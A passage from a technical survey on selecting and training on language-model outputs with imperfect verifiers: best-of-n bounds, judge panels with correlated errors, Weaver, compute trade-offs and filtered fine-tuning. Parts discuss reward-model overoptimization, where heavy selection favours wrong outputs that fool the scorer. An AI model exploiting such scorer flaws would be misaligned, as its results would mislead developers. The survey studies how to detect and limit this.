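Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high score selects for each in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and that half keeps growing as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires some other kind of error, or noise with a different distribution.

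#### How much a reward model's error can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived guarantees for best-of-n with graded rewards. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested answer checkers.) The guarantees depend on ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and on C, which compares the generator with a better policy that the developer would like to match. C is the better policy's probability for an output divided by the generator's, averaged over the better policy's outputs. The paper calls C coverage, but it is not the same as pass@n. When outputs are simply right or wrong and the better policy is the generator restricted to its correct outputs, C is 1/p.

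With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C/n + √(n·ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the better policy's. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so a reward model's mistakes on rare outputs can matter up to n times as much. The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (C·ε²)^(1/3).

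No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(C·ε²). For C = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.014, compared with 0.058 for best-of-n at its best n. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss from a large n grows like √(n·ε²), so a tighter proof could not rule out this growth. They point out that a developer may have no way of knowing the n at which performance starts to decline, particularly for an individual prompt.

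Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the strength of selection with a setting that is separate from the number of samples. It draws n responses and uses their scores to compute a cutoff. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Extra samples only bring the procedure closer to its intended distribution, so they do not push it towards ever more extreme scores. With the right setting, it achieves the best possible guarantee on its shortfall.

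Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with four reward models, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to generate the responses. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method could use up to that many.

| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ARMO (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
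| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The MMLU rows cover exam questions in mathematics and chemistry. With the weakest reward model, the highest-scoring of 8,192 GSM8K answers was less accurate than a single answer. With the Llama reward model, best-of-n showed no disadvantage even at this size. Most differences between the methods are within the margin of error, about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other tasks. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution setting but did not tune n for best-of-n.

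#### The reply

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-n came out badly in the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, because of how that paper measured error and success. Doubling every score would change a reward model's squared error but not which output best-of-n selects. Developers also usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons of responses, so a "true" numerical reward may not exist.

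Sriraman and Block therefore measure error by how often the reward model and the true preference disagree about which of two generator responses is better. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting half. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The constructions behind the earlier negative result assign large rewards to a few rare outputs, which affect the average reward a lot but the win rate very little. The pessimistic method can do worse than a simpler rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

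Too large an n still does harm under the new measures, because the bound on the loss contains a term that grows with n times the pairwise error. The simpler rule avoids this problem by having the developer choose a number M, draw n samples and submit a random one from the n/M with the highest scores. M sets the strength of selection, and increasing n only reduces a small sampling error. If M = 4, the submitted answer comes from the top quarter. For the scorer with the 1% flaw, misleading answers are 0.7% of all samples and so 2.8% of that quarter, which leaves an accuracy of 97% however large n becomes.

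The two papers disagree mainly about graded quality. For right-or-wrong tasks, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so the method with the highest accuracy also has the highest win rate. Both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for these tasks, and Sriraman and Block expect it to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune n. When a rare, excellent output is very valuable, as in a search for a new drug candidate or a proof, average reward may describe the goal better than the win rate, and the earlier criticism still applies.

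Mukherjee and colleagues study right-or-wrong tasks in which the developer caps C to limit how far selection can shift the generator's distribution. Drawing until the verifier accepts exceeds any cap below 1/(acceptance rate), which is 3.8 in the running example. They propose a variant that stays within the cap by sometimes keeping outputs the verifier rejects. Their analysis and experiments favour methods of this kind when the cap is tight and best-of-n when it is loose.

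### When scores guide the search

Some systems use the verifier before an output is complete. In beam search, the generator writes several candidates for the next step of a solution, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search extends only the few that score highest. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions independently. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B with two kinds of verifier: value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and process reward models, which score the correctness of each step.

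The table shows how far search was ahead of or behind independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems, in percentage points of coverage.

| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

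Search does clearly better when it produces a single solution but worse when it produces 32, with mostly larger deficits on harder problems. This is despite using more computation, since it generates eight candidates per step for every path it keeps. The gap widened further on difficulty levels missing from the training data, growing from 23.9 to 32.8 points with the value model on level 5.

Yu and colleagues traced most of the value model's failures to selection. In 77–89% of failed searches, some candidates could still have led to the right answer, but the search discarded all of them. Increasing the number of candidates without keeping more paths did not help and sometimes made results worse, as a larger n can for best-of-n. The search never returns to a discarded path, so an early mistake is permanent. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the accuracy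 of the selection step by 2 to 12 points. On the harder sets, the settings that relied least on the scores did better than the one that relied on them most.

These results measure coverage, not how often the final submission would be right. A developer who samples independently must still pick one of the 32 solutions, and an unreliable verifier could erase much of the advantage.

### Choosing a selection rule

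A developer can check for a reversal before choosing n. For each pilot problem, they draw as many samples as they would in deployment, score them all, and label only the top-scoring sample at each of a few values of n. With 100 problems, comparing n = 10 with n = 100 takes at most 200 labels. If the top-scoring samples are correct less often at n = 100 than at n = 10, the highest scores are misleading.

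A fully labelled pilot is enough to estimate best-of-n accuracy for every n up to the number of samples per problem. If a problem has m labelled samples with distinct scores, the sample ranked i-th from the top has the highest score in a random draw of n with probability C(m − i, n − 1)/C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these probabilities over the correct samples gives the expected accuracy. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this type. The estimate misses errors too rare to appear in the pilot. With the 1% scorer, for example, 32 samples from a problem have only a 20% chance of containing a misleading answer.

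Reading the highest-scoring wrong outputs also helps. If they share a feature, such as a stock phrase or a missing final step, the developer may be able to fix the verifier instead of working around it.

Capping n is the simplest protection, but one cap rarely suits every problem. With the 1% scorer, the best n is 11 for a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time and 55 for one it solves 2% of the time. Using 55 for both would cut accuracy on the easier problem from 91% to 68%, and using 11 would cut it on the harder one from 39% to 18%.

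A threshold avoids this compromise when scores mean the same thing on different problems. With a threshold that admits every correct answer, the same scorer reaches 98% precision on the easier problem after an average of 3 draws, and 67% on the harder one after an average of 34. The threshold should come from labelled data, because the strictest setting is not necessarily the most precise. If scores run higher on some problems than on others, a fixed threshold may accept almost everything on one problem and nothing on another.

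Picking at random from a top fraction doesn't require comparable scores, but the fraction must not be much larger than the base rate of correct outputs. When only 2% of outputs are correct, at most 8% of the top quarter can be correct. If final answers are easy to compare, the developer can instead choose the most common final answer among the top-scoring solutions. Cobbe and colleagues got their best results on GSM8K by doing this with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, or with about the top 30 of 3,200.

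## Whether to buy more checking

Once false positives limit success, extra samples add little, and a developer may gain more by improving the check. The developer could add a second verifier, call the same judge repeatedly, add more test cases, or use tools that recompute parts of a solution. Each option lowers the FPR only to the extent that it catches wrong outputs the existing verifier accepts.

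### Requiring two verifiers to agree

In the running example, the odds that an accepted output is correct are 9:4. Suppose the developer adds a second verifier with the same TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.1, and keeps only the outputs that both accept. If the two err independently, they both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct outputs and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 81, the odds become 81:4, and precision rises from 0.69 to 0.95. The second verifier needs to check only the 26% of outputs that the first accepts, but the developer has to draw about 5.9 outputs for each one accepted, instead of 3.8.

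If the two verifiers always give the same verdict, the pair still has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, so the second one adds nothing. For cases in between, both verifiers accept a wrong output with probability 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong outputs. The table assumes the same correlation on correct outputs.

| Correlation ρ | TPR of the pair | FPR of the pair | Precision at p = 0.2 |
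|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.055 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the pair's FPR.

Accepting whatever *either* verifier accepts has the opposite effect. With independent errors, TPR rises to 0.99, but FPR rises to 0.19 and precision falls to 0.57. Some developers use this rule to recover correct answers, by having a language model review those that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system that improved reinforcement learning by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but the reviewing model's FPR was not reported. That rate can greatly affect precision. With the two MATH-500 verifiers compared earlier, whose FPRs were 0% and 33.6%, this rule would cut precision at p = 0.2 from 1 to about 0.4.

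### When a majority vote lowers precision

Calling the same judge several times and taking the majority is a cheaper way to get more verdicts. If the calls were independent, a majority of three would raise a TPR of 0.9 to 0.972 and lower an FPR of 0.1 to 0.028. But repeated calls are rarely independent, because a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will probably accept it again.

Iyengar derives the condition under which such a vote backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the TPR and FPR of a single call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. The precision ceiling with k calls is

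p·Tₖ / (p·Tₖ + (1 − p)·Fₖ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·(Fₖ/Tₖ))

The number of calls affects this only through Fₖ/Tₖ, and a larger ratio means a lower ceiling. The vote therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when Fₖ/Tₖ > F₁/T₁, which rearranges to

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In words, wrong acceptances must grow by a larger factor than right ones.

This can happen because majority voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict on each answer nearly certain. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and the judge accepts each of these on 75% of calls. It accepts each of the other wrong answers on 5% of calls. It always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. A single call has an FPR of 47%, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts every convincing wrong answer, so the FPR rises to 60% while the TPR stays at 90%. At p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 0.56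 to 0.50. However, a higher FPR doesn't always mean a lower ceiling. If the judge instead accepted each correct answer on 60% of calls, the vote would raise the TPR from 60% to 100% and the ceiling from 0.46 to 0.53.

The same algebra applies to other voting rules. In the first example, requiring all nine calls to accept would cut the FPR to 4.5%, leave the TPR at 90% and raise the ceiling to 0.93. In the second, this rule would reject 99% of correct answers and lower the ceiling to 0.13. The best rule depends on how consistently the judge accepts correct answers.

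Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama 3.1 70B that eight language-model judges had already assessed. Each "call" was a random draw from the eight judges.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which the ceiling fell or rose | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
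| Average ceiling | 0.718 to 0.717 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in success, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the gain from extra calls grew with the number of samples, from 1.2 points with 4 samples to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Extra calls raise the ceiling on success, and more samples bring success closer to that ceiling.

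### How far judges share their errors

Using judges from different companies might seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

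effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so at the same average correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Its best member alone was right on 71.8%, and independent judges with the same error patterns would be expected to reach 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these may not be real errors, because people also disagree about some sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. Prompting the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

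Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Although these frontier judges came from different providers, they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. This result is consistent with the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that a verifier should come from a different family than the generator, because that finding concerns how well a judge catches the generator's mistakes, not how much a second judge adds to the first.

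Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three-model panel alone reached 93.3%. The effective number of votes measures how independent the judges are, and independent judges that are often wrong may add little accuracy.

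Better voting formulas have not helped much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Hossain and colleagues designed two rules that discount overlapping votes and screened them on 11 sets of factual and coding tasks. The rules did not meet all the criteria set in advance, which included beating a plain majority, on any of the sets.

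### Learning how much to trust each verifier

Weighting helps more when verifiers differ widely in quality. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver has very few labels to work with, so it estimates each verifier's error rates from how often the verifiers agree.

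Weaver first converts every score into a yes/no verdict and discards the least useful verifiers. If verifiers i and j err independently given correctness, then

share of outputs that both accept = p·TPRᵢ·TPRⱼ + (1 − p)·FPRᵢ·FPRⱼ

share that i accepts = p·TPRᵢ + (1 − p)·FPRᵢ

The left-hand sides can be computed without labels, and p comes from labels on about 1% of the questions. With many verifiers, the pairs give enough equations to estimate all the TPRs and FPRs. Weaver then applies Bayes' rule to each response. An acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by TPR/FPR, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). For example, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 9 if the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, but by 1.2 if the rates are 0.6 and 0.5.

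The method's weak point is the independence assumption. If three judges, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, always agreed, the formula would multiply the odds by 729 when the evidence justified only a factor of 9. Shared errors also make verifiers look more accurate than they are, because the method infers accuracy from agreement.

The results were strong all the same. The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 100 responses per question.

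| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote on answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Unweighted average of ten top reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

On two of the four sets, the unweighted average of ten reward models did worse than taking the first response. Gains from adding verifiers to Weaver shrank as the ensemble grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples. They also tried fitting separate models to questions grouped by their share of correct responses, but a developer without labels would not know those shares.

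Running every verifier on 100 responses takes far more computation than generating the responses. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to predict Weaver's combined score, kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%. It was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, so it may not transfer to a new task.

A later test gave mixed results. Using the scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released, Iyengar found that the response with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was correct on only about 43%, less than the 46–49% for a single judge call. The original test reached 72% on GPQA, but it used the smaller Diamond set and Llama 3.3, whereas Iyengar used 646 questions and Llama 3.1 responses. It is unclear which difference explains the drop.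 These results are a reason to test a combined score on the intended task before relying on it.

Another option that takes little compute is to compare a question's responses with one another. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a single-layer network that scores each response using the generator's internal states for all of them. It improved best-of-64 accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6% over strong baselines. Scoring 16 responses took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that reads them all and picks one. The method requires labelled training problems. It also requires access to the generator's internal states, so it does not work with a model available only through an API.

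### More tests and tools that recompute

A test suite already requires unanimous agreement, because a program must pass every test. Rerunning the same tests adds nothing if the program is deterministic, but a test on a new kind of input can catch errors that the others miss. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests lowered measured pass@k by as much as 19.3–28.9%. Extra effort can also be concentrated on the worst suites. In the MBPP audit described earlier, repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the false positives.

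Tools can do something similar for mathematics. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) studies small models that check their own solutions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters became much worse at checking sums as the number of three-digit terms grew, but letting it write and run code removed most of the decline. T1 therefore checks in two stages. The model first turns a solution's reasoning into a short program, an interpreter runs it, and T1 discards the solution if the result disagrees with it. A reward model then scores only the remaining solutions. For factual questions, T1 uses a document search instead of the interpreter.

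With many samples and this check, the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Kang and colleagues had trained the small model to verify by fine-tuning it on checks written by a larger one. They also prove, for a simple case with two possible outputs, that best-of-n is more accurate when the verifier rejects more wrong outputs.

An interpreter doesn't make a language model's arithmetic mistakes, so its errors should overlap less with a judge's errors than a second judge's would. They are only partly independent, though, because the small model still writes the program. If a solution misreads the question, a program based on its reasoning will probably repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

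### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

Checks that generate long text use computation that could go to sampling more solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with language-model verifiers that write out their reasoning. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, generating S solutions and checking each one V times takes as much computation as generating S·(1 + λV) unchecked solutions. The paper's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B verifier wrote checks about twice as long as solutions, so one solution with 32 checks took about as much computation as 65 unchecked ones.

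The alternative, voting, was to use all the compute to generate solutions and then submit the most common answer. On MATH, checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting's best result and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. On a harder competition with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it needed 4 times as much compute to match voting and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate but used 256 times as much compute. A verifier without fine-tuning needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned one to reach the same accuracy.

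Singhi and colleagues then worked out how best to split each budget C between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

Iyengar compared an adaptation of this rule with the pilot-based planner SPLIT, using the eight judges and counting one judge call as equal to one solution in the budget. The figures are the percentage points by which each rule fell short of the best split in hindsight.

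| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, using the judges' measured behaviour | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Singhi and colleagues' rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The rule matched SPLIT on MATH-500 but scored more than a point lower on GPQA, where extra calls help more. Although nine calls raise the ceiling on GPQA, always making nine was the worst choice on both sets because each solution then takes five times as much compute as with one call. The rule's 12-point loss on MATH in the earlier comparison came from always using the strongest generator, which the original study did not address.

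### Testing for shared errors before paying

A developer can check whether a second verifier is worth adding by running it on the pilot outputs that the first one accepted. This measures the benefit directly, without an estimate of the correlation between the verifiers. In the running example, the first verifier accepted 180 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones. An independent second verifier would accept about 162 of the correct outputs and 8 of the wrong ones, raising precision from 0.69 to 0.95. If it instead accepted 165 and 40, its likelihood ratio on these outputs would be only 1.8, and precision would rise only to 0.80.

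To evaluate repeated calls, the developer can call the judge nine times on each labelled output and compute the TPR and FPR under several rules, such as a single call, a majority and unanimity. On any one problem, a rule raises the precision ceiling only if its ratio of TPR to FPR is higher than a single call's. Pooled rates can therefore be misleading, so the developer should calculate precision for each problem and then average the results.

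The effective number of votes is a useful first screen for a large panel. Kohli found that the estimate settles after about 200 labelled items and advises caution when the estimate is below half the number of judges. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels. Samples of this size are large enough to detect strong overlap but, by the 3/n rule, too small to confirm a very low FPR for the combined verifiers.

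Some judges can also fail together even when the average correlation across the panel is low. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on up to 20% of response pairs, all of them pairs where judges biased by response order had favoured the other answer. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's apparent size rose from 3.4 to 6.0 votes. Reading the wrong outputs that most judges accept can reveal such a group, and may also show which test or tool would catch those outputs.

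## Training once on the accepted samples

A developer who selects among samples has to generate and check several for every question, about four in the running example. Training on the accepted samples could let the model give answers of similar quality in a single attempt. How much of the gain carries over depends on what the model learns from the wrong samples that the verifier accepts.

### The target of one round

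Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training texts. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model produces each output as often as it occurs in the training set. If the set contains only accepted samples, the new model's accuracy on a problem equals the verifier's precision on that problem. In the running example, single-attempt accuracy would rise from 0.20 to 0.69. Such a model improves on the original whenever precision exceeds the base rate, which is again the condition TPR > FPR.

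Reinforcement learning aims for nearly the same distribution as training on accepted samples. Suppose an accepted output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and the developer subtracts a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original generator. The best distribution under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. This increases the probability of accepted outputs relative to rejected ones by a factor of e^(1/β), while the proportions within each group stay the same. Dorner and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, this distribution approaches that of rejection sampling.

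For the running example, the formula gives:

| β | Weight of an accepted output relative to a rejected one | Share of outputs the verifier accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 26% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 49% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 72% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 98% | 0.68 |
| Approaching 0 | unlimited | 100% | 0.69 |

This limit helps explain why fine-tuning a model on its own accepted samples is competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward, a finding by Xiong and colleagues that Dorner and colleagues cite. It also suggests that the precision ceiling may apply to models trained by reinforcement learning.

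Even a tiny penalty favours the generator's own mix of correct and wrong accepted outputs, and the accuracy of 0.69 depends on that mix. If β is exactly zero, however, every distribution over accepted outputs earns the full reward, including one made up entirely of false positives.

### When wrong labels cancel out

A model that imitates its training data reproduces wrong examples in proportion to their number. A classifier that gives only its best guess can do better, because a minority of wrong labels may not change that guess. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this happens in a simple setting.

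Feng and colleagues draw data points from two equally common classes, each normally distributed (a Gaussian mixture). The generator is a linear classifier that labels the points, sometimes incorrectly. The verifier is a second linear classifier, and only labels that match its own are kept. Feng and colleagues then fit a third linear classifier to the kept labels and measure how often its predictions match those of the best possible classifier.

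With unlimited data, the outcome is all or nothing. The third classifier always agrees with the best one if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and never agrees with it if the error rate is above this value, which Feng and colleagues call the breakdown point. Since the error rate is 1 − p, the condition for success is

1 − p < TPR / (TPR + FPR)

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

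(1 − p)·FPR < p·TPR

The left side is the share of samples that are wrong and accepted, and the right side is the share that are correct and accepted. The condition therefore requires precision, the fraction of accepted samples that are correct, to be above one half.

Suppose 70% of the generator's labels are wrong and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The breakdown point is 0.75 and precision is 0.27/0.48 = 0.56, so the theorem predicts full recovery. The next table compares this learner with an imitator.

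| Wrong labels before filtering | TPR | FPR | Precision | Imitator's accuracy | Feng and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.56 | rises from 0.30 to 0.56 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | rises from 0.20 to 0.43 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 | falls from 0.60 to 0.56 | 100% |

In the second row, filtering more than doubles the imitator's accuracy, but the classifier learns the opposite of every true label. In the third row, filtering lowers the imitator's accuracy but doesn't harm the classifier, because correct labels were already in the majority.

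The theorem assumes that the verifier is equally reliable on both classes and keeps or drops each label independently. It also assumes that all pairs of examples from the same class are about equally similar, so the classifier cannot separately fit a cluster of mostly mislabeled examples.

Free-form text breaks these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the threshold. With two classes, all wrong labels for a point are the same, but a maths problem has many possible wrong answers. If 30% of accepted solutions end in the right answer and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, the right answer is still the most common. This protection disappears if the wrong labels follow the mistakes the model makes most often. A language model that samples its outputs also behaves partly like the imitator, since it reproduces a mixture of answers instead of always choosing the most common one.

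Unlimited data is a strong assumption too. When Feng and colleagues simulated limited data with their weakest verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. The best amount of data may therefore depend on the verifier.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues next trained transformers to predict the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 symmetric matrices. The generator, trained on 200,000 exact examples, came within 1% of the true values on 20.2% of new matrices with its first prediction. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, the best candidate was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was within 1% for only 19.2%.

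To study imperfect verifiers, Feng and colleagues accepted every correct prediction and let wrong ones through with a fixed probability, so the TPR was 1 and they could choose the FPR. They then trained new transformers from scratch on up to 10 million accepted examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With no verifier, the new model did worse than the generator even with 50 times the original amount of data. They call this model collapse.

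A model that perfectly imitated unfiltered data would have matched the generator's accuracy, so the new models lost some accuracy in copying. They overtook the generator only when the breakdown point reached about 0.65 (an FPR of 0.54). At a base rate of 20.2%, precision was then about 32%, so the practical break-even precision in this experiment was well above the base rate but below 50%.

Feng and colleagues interpret the crossover at 0.65 as the phase transition their theorem predicts, because they consider it close to the generator's error rate. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of 0.80, so the agreement is loose. The task also differs from the theorem's setting, because a "wrong" prediction may miss by only 1.5% and still be useful for training. The experiment supports the ranking of verifiers by breakdown point better than it supports the exact threshold.

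The choice of starting model also mattered. The generator was right about 66% of the time with a tolerance of 2%. Feng and colleagues trained several models on a million examples from its 50-candidate search.

| Starting point | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| New model, trained from scratch | – | 84.0% |
| The generator itself | 66% | 74.1% |
| A separate model of similar accuracy | 62% | 82.6% |
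| A much stronger model | 93% | 87.3% |

Training the generator further on its own outputs gave the worst of these results, and learning from a weaker model made the strong model less accurate. STaR avoids fine-tuning the latest generator on its own outputs by restarting from the original model. The eigenvalue result may not transfer to large language models.

The second experiment used a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of the dataset, then had it summarize all the articles. They used different methods to select the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries and fine-tuned Llama-2 on the selection. They scored the results by Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the professional one.

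Selecting by the Rouge-1 score itself worked best. The top 12.5% of generated summaries made better training data than the professional summaries for the whole dataset. Computing this score requires the professional summaries, so the result shows how much useful material the generator produces, not what a developer could achieve without them.

The more realistic rules kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity under a chosen model. Perplexity reflects how likely a model is to produce a text, rather than how good the text is. When Llama-2 selected the summaries, the new model beat the generator. When a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected them, the result was about as good as random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's scores being less correlated with what Llama-2 writes, and to self-selection favouring examples that are easy to learn.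 Their estimate of the breakdown point, extended to give each summary partial credit according to its score, correctly ranked Llama-3 as the weaker selector before any training. The gain from self-selection did not come from selection alone, because the selected data also covered articles that the generator had never seen in training.

### How much each correct example is worth

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how precision affects training, using language models that write code. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who used 15 models as both generators and verifiers.) They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions to introductory programming problems, and it then solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on one attempt. Next they trained it on 1,300 of its own programs, using the full set of hidden tests to decide which were correct. They varied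 precision by replacing correct programs with wrong ones for the same problems, and kept everything else fixed.

| Precision of the training set | Gain in points | Gain if strictly proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The figures average 23 training runs, and none of the deviations from proportionality is statistically significant. The results show no abrupt change at one half. The model improved even with three wrong programs for every correct one, which fits the argument that wrong programs fail in too many different ways for the model to learn a single wrong answer from them.

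The top row also shows how far a real round of training can fall short of its target. A model that perfectly imitated fully correct data would solve every problem in the training set, but the trained model's accuracy on new problems rose only from 20.4% to about 28%.

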